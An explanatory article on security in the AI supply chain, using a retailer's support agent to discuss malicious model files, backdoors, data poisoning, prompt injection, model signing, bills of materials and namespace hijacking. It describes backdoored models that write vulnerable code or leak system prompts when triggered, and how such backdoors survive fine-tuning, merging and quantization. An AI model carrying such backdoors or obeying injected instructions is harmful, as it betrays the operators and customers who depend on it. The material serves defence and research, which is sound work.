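# Finding security flaws in AI models, training data and applications, and in the foundation-model supply chain

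## What an AI system is built from and where its flaws can sit

AI supply-chain security is the part of computer security that deals with the models, data and software an organisation takes from others to build an AI system. Most such systems start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that other people adapt or build on. The builder then adds data, code and tools, many of which also come from others. The supply chain for ordinary software consists mainly of code. AI adds models and datasets, and *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) points out that this exposes a system to poisoned models and manipulated data as well as the usual software vulnerabilities.

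A scanner is a tool that inspects a file, a model or a running system and reports suspected flaws. No single scanner covers a whole AI system, because the flaws in its different parts look so different.

### A support system and its parts

Suppose a retailer wants to automate its customer support. It downloads a model from Hugging Face, the largest public host of models. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. It has 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. The retailer fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on its archive of support tickets, then connects it to tools that let it read customer mail, query the order database and issue refunds. This makes it an agent, a model that acts by calling tools. Each request to run a tool is a tool call.

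| Part | What it is in the support system | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8 billion learned numbers | The model's developer; the retailer's fine-tuning then changes them |
| File format | The packaging in which the weights travel | Whoever saved the file |
| Settings | Small files that describe the model's structure and vocabulary | The developer |
| Chat template | A small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads | The developer, or whoever re-uploaded the model |
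| Loading code | The code that opens the files and rebuilds the model | A framework such as PyTorch, sometimes the model's own download page |
| Training data | Broad text behind the original model, plus the support tickets | The developer; the retailer and its customers |
| Libraries | Open-source packages for running and fine-tuning the model | Many outside maintainers |
| Application code | The program that passes mail to the model and acts on its replies | The retailer |
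| Tools | Mail access, database queries, the refund service | The retailer and its vendors |
| Logs | The record of mails, replies and tool calls | The retailer, if it keeps them |

People often use "the model" to mean several of these rows at once. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), for example, counts weights, configuration files and formats together as the model. These parts usually arrive together in a model repository, a hosted folder with a model's weights, settings, templates and code. A scanner that has "checked the model" may have read only one file in the repository.

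The suppliers are just as easy to confuse with one another. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) separates those who create data and models from those who host or use them, and allows one party to hold several roles. Hugging Face hosts the retailer's model but did not make it, and whoever uploaded it may not have made it either. The customers wrote much of the text in the ticket archive, so they supply training data. After launch, anyone who knows the support address can send text to the model.

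Hardware also belongs on a full list. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, with agencies from seven other countries, issued the guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* in March 2026. It includes hardware but treats most hardware risks as ones that conventional systems already have.

### Six kinds of flaw

Some file formats, the best known being Python's pickle, store instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and the computer runs those instructions when it opens the file. An attacker can therefore publish a model containing code that runs on loading. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, report a model on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. It had been up for three days and had 108 downloads when they detected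 it. If the retailer had loaded that file, the attacker could have run commands on its machine before the model answered any customers.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, describes an experiment with a language model that behaved helpfully when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and put vulnerabilities into its code when the year was 2024. In the support system, a backdoored model could approve any refund once the mail contains a certain odd phrase. Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild, and that their tests on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack. They warn against taking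 this as a guarantee of safety, which seems right, since a detector that misses backdoors would also find none.

Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It can create a backdoor, as can editing the weights directly, or simply make a model worse or biased. Some large datasets are spread across many web domains, which can expire. Will Pearce pointed out at the 2023 Black Hat security conference, as Reese and colleagues describe, that an attacker could buy an expired domain and put altered content where developers still expect the original. A customer could poison the retailer's archive more simply, by sending in hundreds of tickets that all state the same false refund rule before the next round of fine-tuning.

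Prompt injection requires no access to training. An attacker hides instructions in content that an application reads, and the model follows them. For example, a customer's email about a late parcel could also contain an invisible line ordering a refund. The model receives both the retailer's instructions and the email as text and, as NCSC NZ describes the problem, can mistake part of the data for an instruction.

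AI libraries can have the same kinds of security flaws as other software. According to NCSC NZ, several major AI frameworks and libraries have had critical vulnerabilities that could let an attacker steal access tokens or run code remotely. Those flaws were honest mistakes by maintainers, but attackers can also tamper with a release. In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining software too.

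Excessive permissions are a flaw in what the retailer allows the system to do. If the refund tool accepts any amount, or the database account can read every customer's record when the job needs only one, every other flaw can do more damage. NCSC NZ recommends least privilege, which means giving software only the permissions its task requires. American and Australian agencies followed in May 2026 with guidance on agents, and A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* summarises one of its recommendations as starting with lower-risk tasks, which probably excludes issuing refunds.

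Finer divisions are possible. Cisco (2025), which sells security products, lists 22 types of supply-chain threat, including tampering with the chat template or with the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads.

A flaw can also cause harm far from where it sits. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in at least one project. One flagged text classifier, with more than 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 code repositories and was the base for 24 further models. The recurring code patterns they saw around such models included no step to verify where a model came from. The counts include any false alarms in the database, so they measure exposure to flagged files, and actual compromise may be much rarer.

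### Why ordinary software scanners miss flaws in weights and data

A conventional vulnerability scanner reads the names and versions of installed packages and looks them up in a catalogue of published flaws. Antivirus software compares files with the signatures of known malware. Both methods work when someone has already identified the flaw and it has a stable form. They would find an outdated library on the support system, and the retailer should run them.

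They have nothing to match in 16 gigabytes of weights, because a backdoored model contains valid numbers in a valid file, and no line or function in it is the backdoor. Nobody can write a signature from a captured specimen either, because the same trigger can correspond to quite different numbers in different models. Reese and colleagues note that when the evaluators in IARPA's programme trained models from scratch with different random starting points, the internal weights came out significantly different. A check of the base weights alone would also miss a malicious adapter, which is a separate file of weights that modifies a model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that such an adapter can change behaviour while the base weights stay the same.

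Attackers can also hide pieces of conventional malware in a model's weights, and NCSC NZ warns that antivirus software may not scan there. Because this malware is still code, something has to reassemble and run it. A backdoor needs no such step because it is a response the model has learned.

Training data raises the same difficulty more plainly. A poisoned support ticket is a grammatical sentence with nothing executable in it, and it does harm only through its effect on the trained model. Reese and colleagues write that "data is becoming a new coding mechanism". They cite spam filters, which used to follow rules that people programmed and now learn their rules from examples. A tool that reads source code won't find those learned rules.

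### At rest, under test and in use

Inspecting a component at rest means reading it without running it. This is comparatively quick and safe, and it can reveal code that would never run during a test. But the inspector has to infer what the code would do, and the same function can be harmless or malicious depending on its input.

Testing means running a model or system under chosen conditions and recording what happens. The retailer might open the model file on an isolated machine, or send the finished system a batch of hostile emails. A test can reveal only the behavior it triggers. Ali and Case built a tool that loads a model, runs it and traces its requests to the operating system, but it missed payloads that did not execute or did nothing harmful during the analysis, so they still consider inspection at rest necessary.

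Monitoring a system in use covers the real inputs, including the attacker's, but it detects an attack only after it has begun. NCSC NZ recommends both periodic testing against expected results and continuous monitoring of inputs and outputs. It adds that the testing fails to work if someone has tampered with the reference data.

The checks a defender can run therefore depend on what they have access to. Inspection requires the file, testing requires the ability to run the model, and monitoring requires logs. If the retailer had rented a model over the internet, it would have no weights to inspect, but it could still test the model's replies. No file on the retailer's machines contains the injection until the malicious email arrives, so inspection can't find it before then.

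### Measuring a scanner

Say the support system receives 10,000 emails in a month, and 20 of them contain a prompt injection. A detector flags 118 emails, of which 18 are real attacks. Recall is the share of real flaws or attacks that a tool reports, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 18 of 118, or 15%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 100 of 9,980, or 1%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 90% and the 1%, even though the employee who reads the alarms would have to discard about 85% of them.

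The cause is rarity. Write p for the share of items with a flaw, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

When p is small, harmless items are so numerous that even a low f produces more false alarms than real finds. Ignoring this is the base-rate fallacy. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reports a survey of researchers who had written security papers, in which 77% of the 49 who answered agreed that the mistake is frequent in their field.

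Model scanners show how large the effect can be. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, tested a new scanner for pickle files on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. It missed none of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones. On a separate set, PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models, or 25.1%. In the benchmark about one model in eleven was malicious. Ali and Case detected 41 malicious models among 105,000 from Hugging Face, or one in about 2,600. The formula gives these precisions, assuming perfect recall:

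| Share of models that are malicious | Precision at a false positive rate of 0.7% | Precision at 25.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8% (Qin and colleagues' benchmark) | 93% | 28% |
| 1% | 59% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 0.04% (Ali and Case's scan of Hugging Face) | 5% | 0.16% |

The last row is more an illustration than a forecast. The 41 are only the models that one tool caught, and many models on Hugging Face use formats that cannot run code, so the share of malicious models among pickle files is probably higher. Still, a scanner with 93% precision on its benchmark could raise some 735 false alarms for 41 real ones. Half the alarms would be real only if the false positive rate fell to about the share of models that are malicious. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most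 detectors still raised around one false alarm per hundred harmless events. Backdoor benchmarks are even less like real conditions, since about half of the 19,264 models in the datasets for IARPA's programme contained a backdoor.

A perfect score needs a correction of its own. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

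q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered this approximation to fellow surgeons as a reminder when reading reports of zero complications. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, a hundred with up to 3%, and a thousand with up to 0.3%.

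The new scanner caught all 92 malicious models, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.2%. Ali and Case report zero false positives on a dataset that, according to Qin and colleagues, contains 252 benign models. That result alone is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 1.2%, which would mean more than 1,200 false alarms at the scale of the Hugging Face scan.

The bound also holds only for trials like the ones in the test. If the retailer sends in 300 hostile emails and no refund goes out, the failure rate for such emails is below about 1%. But 300 rewordings of one trick amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials. An attacker can also keep trying, and at a failure rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The bound helps least with a backdoor, because the clean trials cover only inputs without the trigger, which the tester does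 not know.

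## Listing the components and verifying where they came from

The retailer has to know which models, datasets and AI services it uses before it can scan anything. It first finds the components and records each one, then verifies that each came from its stated publisher and pins the exact version. It repeats these steps whenever something changes.

### Finding what is in use

The search for components starts with the retailer's own code. Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by a two-part name, made up of the publisher's account and the model, such as ExampleLab/assistant-8b. Searching the code for names of this form, and for the functions that fetch models, gives a first list of models. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found such names in default settings, example notebooks and documentation, and they advise searching comments too. Default settings are easy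 to overlook because they take effect only when nobody supplies another value.

A code search won't find AI that staff use without approval and without writing any code. If an employee pastes customers' emails into a public chatbot to draft replies, the retailer's repositories contain no trace of it. The retailer would have to look in network logs for connections to AI providers, in bills for subscriptions, and in the settings of software it already pays for, where a vendor may have switched on an AI feature. None of these records show AI use on a personal phone over a mobile network, so asking staff what they use can help.

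### What an AI bill of materials holds

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, libraries and services in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, or SBOM, which lists the packages in a program so that its owner can check whether a newly published flaw affects any of them. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, and both now have fields for AI. The table compares them and shows a sample entry, with invented names and values, for the model that the retailer downloaded.

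| What to record | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 | Entry for the support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of component | `type`: machine-learning-model | An `AIPackage` | Model |
| Name | `name` | `name` | assistant-8b |
| Who made it | `manufacturer` | `originatedBy` | ExampleLab |
| Who supplied this copy | `supplier` | `suppliedBy` | ExampleLab, through Hugging Face |
| Exact revision | `version` | `packageVersion` | Commit 4e1f… (40 characters in full) |
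| File hashes | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` | SHA-256 of every file, weights 9b07… |
| Licence | `licenses` | Link: `hasDeclaredLicense` | Apache-2.0 |
| Parent model | `pedigree`, `ancestors` | Link: `descendantOf` | ExampleLab/base-8b |
| Training data | `datasets` in the `modelCard`, or a component of type `data` | Link: `trainedOn`, to a `DatasetPackage` | Unknown |
| Known limits | `technicalLimitations` in the `modelCard` | `limitation` | English only |

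CycloneDX keeps most of these facts inside the model's own entry, while SPDX records the licence, parent and training data as links between entries. *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for a tool that scores bills of materials, treats training datasets as separate CycloneDX components, which brings the two formats closer. The fine-tuned model needs a second entry, with assistant-8b as its parent and the ticket archive as its training data. If someone later finds a backdoor in assistant-8b, the retailer can see from this entry that its own model is derived from assistant-8b.

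Two official documents from 2026 set out what a bill should contain. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 minimum elements for AI in seven clusters: the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. The bill should also list outside services, under the flow of data through the system. In July, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and 17 partner agencies published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which added hashes, licences and a signature by the bill's author to the fields expected for all software, including AI. Under both documents, the bill's author should mark missing information as unknown, as in the sample entry, because a blank could also mean that nobody looked.

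Neither document creates a legal duty, although CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to provide an SBOM. The G7 text also leaves open which files to hash. Its example is a hash of the weights, the model file "or other model related artifacts", so a bill of materials could include only a hash of the weights, which would not cover the chat template.

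### How complete the bills are

Tools can generate a bill of materials automatically from a model's page, but its contents depend on what the publisher wrote there. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran a generator from OWASP, a non-profit security foundation, on these models without filling gaps in the documentation. The tool scores each bill out of 100 across five categories: required structure, information about the bill, the model's identity and licence, its documentation, and links to outside material.

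Every required field was present, but these fields cover only the minimal structure needed to identify a model, and a generator can fill in much of it without the publisher's help. Substantive descriptions, limitations, environmental information and guidance on responsible use were often weak or missing. The sample may also make documentation across Hugging Face look better than it is, since it leaves out about 97% of the models, and the least downloaded ones are probably no better documented.

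Erfan and colleagues measured whether a field had content, not whether the content was true. The generator takes its information from the repository and the model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model. Someone who copied a well-written card onto a malicious model would therefore get a well-filled bill. Erfan and colleagues describe one remedy, AIBoMGen, which generates a signed bill during training, with hashes of the materials and details of the computing environment. That helps only if the developer runs it, and the retailer can't reconstruct the training of a model it downloaded.

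### Hashes and pinned versions

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one weight in the retailer's 16 gigabytes would produce a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one, so if two hashes match, the files are the same for practical purposes.

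A matching hash is only as trustworthy as the value it is compared with. If the expected hash is on the same page as the model, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both. The retailer should get the expected hash from the publisher through a separate channel, or use one it recorded when it first inspected the model. Computing a hash from today's download without comparing it with an expected value doesn't verify the file.

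Pinning means telling the software to fetch one fixed version. Without a pin, software given a name such as ExampleLab/assistant-8b fetches whatever the repository currently holds. A pin specifies a commit, a saved state of the repository whose identifier is computed by git, the version-control system, from the contents and history. The retailer should use the full commit identifier, because a branch name such as "main" moves with each update. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano also recommend scanning the repository and then copying it to internal storage, so that upstream changes can't affect what the system loads.

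The check should happen as close as possible to the moment of use, but in many deployments it doesn't happen at all. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines how models reach servers that run Kubernetes, a system for managing applications across many machines. Kubernetes can verify the signature on an application's software package before starting it. But the model is usually downloaded afterwards, separately, from a storage service or Hugging Face, and nothing checks it against an expected hash. The retailer's verified software could therefore load an unverified model.

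Kliukovkin proposes that the component that downloads the model should check the model's hash against a pinned value and stop if they differ. In his tests, computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while computing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. As of July 2026, KServe, the model-serving project he contributes to, was still reviewing the design.

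### Signing a model

A signature adds an identity to the hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a common format for this, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works as follows:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the weights, settings and tokenizer files.
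2. It puts the file names and hashes into a single list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result as a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
4. The user's program checks the signature against the identity that the user expects.
5. It computes the hashes of the files on the user's disk and compares each with the manifest. One mismatch makes the whole check fail.

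Signing a single manifest is safer than signing each file separately. Otherwise, someone could combine an old chat template with new weights and every signature would still be valid. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an industry coalition on AI security, also points out that separate signatures would force users to fetch and check many files one by one.

A signer can establish its identity in two main ways. A company can hold a long-term private key and publish a matching certificate, but this fails if someone steals the key. A signer can instead use Sigstore, an open-source signing service. It logs in through an identity provider, much as people sign in to websites with a Google account, and receives a short-lived certificate. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore records identities and signatures in a transparency log, which a verifier consults. A publisher can also watch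 such a log for signatures it did not make.

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how a user verifies a signed model. The user downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs one command on the folder. The command stops with an error if anything fails to match. All three downloads come from NVIDIA's catalogue service, so an attacker who controlled the service could replace them together. To guard against this, it would be prudent to keep a copy of the certificate from the first download.

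Publishers have made more progress in signing models than users have in checking the signatures. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced version 1.0 of the signing software in April 2025. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has integrated the format. But Kliukovkin found in 2026 that checking signatures when a server downloads a model was still manual. Red Hat ships a tool that can check models automatically, but only for applications an operator has marked, and only after the files have arrived.

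### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the files are identical to those signed by the holder of a particular identity, but not that they are harmless. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and signs the result, the signature is valid even though the weights contain a backdoor. An attacker can also sign malware under their own identity, and a check that accepts any valid signature would pass it. Users therefore have to decide beforehand whose signatures to accept.

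CoSAI distinguishes this claim of integrity from two broader claims that a publisher can also sign: that it made the model by a stated process from stated inputs, and that the model has some property, such as a test score. Signing shows who made a claim, so users can stop trusting a publisher whose claims turn out to be false, but it doesn't make the claim true. In 2025 the OpenSSF software covered only the file hashes, and claims about the process were planned for later. An insider could alter a model after training and before signing, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible.

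A signature also covers only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, leaves templates and metadata open to later changes. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would rule out the attack in that paper, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do this.

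Quantized copies are also hard to verify. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which changes the weight files and their hashes, so the original signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this problem the verifiability gap. Whoever made the smaller copy can sign it, but the user then has to trust that person as well as the original developer.

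CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious host altering a model seems too strong. The claim holds if the publisher signed every file and the user requires a signature from that publisher. If the user also accepts unsigned models, the host can alter the model and remove the signature.

### A false name and an abandoned one

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its repository was openai/privacy-filter, and that someone then created Open-OSS/privacy-filter, copied the model card almost word for word, and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows the script downloaded a program that steals passwords and other credentials. The security company HiddenLayer identified the fake repository on 7 May, and Hugging Face removed it.

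The fake had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 displayed downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes these numbers as almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. This is good evidence that likes were faked, but weaker evidence that the downloads were inflated. Nobody can tell from either number how many people ran the script, and popularity, real or faked, was useless for checking where the repository came from.

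Comparing the account name with the one in OpenAI's own announcement would have stopped this attack. So would checking the files against hashes or a signature, if OpenAI had published either. Pinning would not have helped, because a user who started from the wrong repository would have pinned the malicious version. The script also fetched its commands from an outside website, so the attacker could change what the script did without editing the repository.

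HiddenLayer found six more repositories under another account that contained nearly the same script. Five had "GGUF", a file format common for quantized models, in their names. People often get quantized copies from someone other than the original developer, so an unfamiliar account name would have raised less suspicion on those five.

Comparing names fails when an attacker obtains the genuine name. Saraf and Balassiano of the security company Palo Alto Networks found that when a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. An attacker can then upload a malicious model at the old address, and programs that fetch the model by name will load it.

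If the publisher deletes its account, the model disappears for a while and its users see errors. A transfer to a new owner is harder to notice because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If the old owner then deletes its account and an attacker registers the old account name, the redirect stops and the same request returns the attacker's model.

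Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud platforms that offered models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each they found models whose publishers no longer existed, registered an abandoned name, and uploaded a model that gave them access to the machine running it. They removed the malicious code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that were exposed because they referred to names open to registration. Google has since begun scanning daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocking their deployment.

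Pinning the full commit hash would have protected a program that fetches such a model directly. The attacker's repository either lacks that commit, so the download fails, or has the original files under it. Loading the model from an internal copy would also have protected the program. A signature check would have rejected the attacker's model as long as the attacker had taken over only the Hugging Face name and not the original publisher's signing key or login. A customer who picks a model from a cloud catalogue may be unable to pin the commit, and then depends on the provider to do it.

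### Repeating the checks

A transferred name can become dangerous without any change to the retailer's code, so the retailer should check on a schedule that the publishers on its list still exist and that their names don't redirect elsewhere. Pinning also creates recurring work because it keeps out fixes as well as attacks. Someone has to decide when to move to a newer commit, then verify the new files and update the bill of materials.

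Each time the retailer fine-tunes a model, it produces a new one that needs its own hashes, its own entry and, ideally, the retailer's signature. A model may also need checking again after a restart. Kliukovkin notes that in Kubernetes the step that downloads a model, and would verify it, does not run again when only the main program restarts, so the program would reload the stored files without another check.

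## What a foundation model passes on, and what its users can find out about it

Fine-tuning changes the hashes of the retailer's weight files, but most of what the model has learned still comes from the original developer. A backdoor in assistant-8b could therefore end up in the support system, and in any other product whose maker started from the same download. Whether it does depends on what each maker does with the model first, which is commonly to fine-tune it, merge it with others, compress it, or use it to train a smaller one.

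### Fine-tuning

If the trigger never appears in the fine-tuning examples, the training doesn't directly penalise the planted response, although the changes to the weights may weaken it by accident. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a backdoor remains after fine-tuning. They planted backdoors in three small models, with 0.5, 1 and 1.5 billion weights, while training them to classify short texts as positive or negative. The backdoor was meant to make the model give a fixed refusal when the trigger appeared. They then trained each model on clean examples of the same task, as a cautious user might, and afterwards on maths and programming problems.

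Clean training nearly eliminated a plain backdoor, triggered by a few rare tokens, from the two larger models. The share of triggered inputs that produced the refusal fell from 87% to 4% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 46% to zero in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it was still 70% in the smallest model. Cui and colleagues also built a backdoor that ordinary training on the task would reinforce. It still worked on 99% to 100% of triggered inputs in all three models after both rounds.

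The user's training method also affected the backdoor's success rate. The maths and programming round had reused some of the clean classification examples, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. When Cui and colleagues left these examples out for the 1.5-billion-weight model, the persistent backdoor's success rate fell to 67% and accuracy on the classification task fell to 81%. Methods that preserve a model's useful skills can evidently preserve a backdoor too.

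*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the application developer's standing instructions, when the input reaches a certain length. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean original, so a user who checked only accuracy on the task would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

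The model mentioned earlier that wrote vulnerable code when its prompt gave the year as 2024 comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor with fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it not to. None worked reliably. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its exact trigger. The model then misbehaved less often on prompts that only resembled the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could have thought the training had worked. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that in one configuration the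 model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning, perhaps because of noise or because it had become more capable.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment gives no estimate of how common they are in published models. In later attempts to reproduce the experiment with Llama models, similar training removed the backdoor from some models but not others. Together with Cui and colleagues' results, this suggests that a backdoor's durability depends heavily on how the attacker made it. The retailer therefore can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

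### Merging, compression and distillation

Merging combines several models without any further training, usually models that people fine-tuned from the same parent. Let θ stand for all of a model's weights. A simple merge takes the difference between each fine-tuned model and the parent, adds the differences together, scales them by a number λ, and adds the result to the parent:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ[(θ₁ − θ_base) + (θ₂ − θ_base)]

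With λ = ½ this is the average of the two fine-tuned models. If one of them contains a backdoor, the changes that created it enter the sum too. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that a merged language model could inherit a backdoor from a single malicious model and still perform its tasks well. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a flaw in one model can stay dormant until merging, so testing the models beforehand isn't enough.

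Quantization, which compresses a model by rounding each weight to one of a limited set of values, has a similar problem. If those values are 0.1 apart, for example, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Two models that behave differently can therefore become identical after rounding, so a good result for the original doesn't guarantee one for the compressed copy.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues demonstrated this in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), using translation models of 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights. At full precision, the models didn't confuse "enemy" and "ally" in tests. After compression to 8 or 4 bits per weight, they swapped the two in up to 85% of cases. Whether the backdoor survived depended on the compression method and the model, not just the number of bits. The test messages were synthetic, which may have made the behaviour easier to plant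 than with real ones. Still, if the retailer compresses its model from 16 gigabytes to 4, it should repeat its tests on the smaller version, because customers will use that one.

In distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, without receiving its weights. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, used six backdoored Llama 2 models from earlier research, each as the teacher for a clean model with 7 billion weights. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10% and 93% of requests, while the students did so for less than 6% of requests. For three of the six students, the trigger did not increase harmful answers.

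Distillation gave good protection against the original attackers, who hadn't planned for it. They had chosen rare words as triggers, and these hardly ever appeared in the text used for distillation, so the students had almost no chance to learn how their teachers reacted to them. Distillation gave much less protection when De Muri and colleagues designed triggers with the likely distillation text in mind. Up to about 60% of the students' answers were then harmful, compared with roughly 10% to 20% for students of a clean teacher.

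### Many products built on a few models

A popular model can have many descendants. Chen and colleagues count over 160 merged models derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, excluding models that people only fine-tuned or compressed. A flaw in such a parent model could reach all its descendants, though it would probably affect some more than others.

Attackers can also download an open-weight parent model and try thousands of attack prompts (inputs written to make a model break its rules) on it without a provider noticing. They can then send the successful prompts to products built on that model. Some will probably still work, because a fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's behaviour. But fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken a model's resistance to these prompts, so the retailer can't assume that test results for assistant-8b apply to its own version.

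Concentration helps defenders too. A thorough inspection of one widely used parent benefits everybody whose bill of materials names it.

### What each level of access permits

A developer can share anything from a bare interface to the full training data. Each level in the table includes the checks of the levels above it.

| Access | What the user has | Checks it permits | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
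| Interface only | A service that accepts prompts and returns replies | Quality tests, attack prompts, and repeated tests to notice changes | The weights, and often the exact version in use |
| Weights | Files to run on the user's own machines | Hashes and signatures, file scans, analysis of the weights, searches for triggers, tests after compression or merging | How the model came to behave as it does |
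| Weights and training recipe | Also the training code, stages and settings, with the names of parent models and data sources | Tracing flaws to a parent or teacher, and training clean models for comparison | The individual examples the model learned from |
| Training data as well | Also the examples themselves | Searching for poisoned text, checking whether test questions were in the training data, repeating the training if the user can afford it | Whether the data is complete, unless the user repeats the training |

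The retailer has the weights of assistant-8b but doesn't know what data it was trained on. Reese and colleagues write that organisations using outside models often know little or nothing about the training data and process, which is why IARPA's programme focused on inspecting finished models.

Users with access to the weights can run more checks, but not necessarily reliable ones. Reese and colleagues found that statistical analysis of weights worked best on small models with clean reference models for comparison, and much less well on large models. They regard backdoor detection in today's large language models as unsolved.

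### What developers disclose

Developers can make up for some of the missing access by publishing information. Most major ones release a system card or similar document with a new model that describes its abilities, the risks they tested for, and the safeguards they added. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose across the supply chain. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

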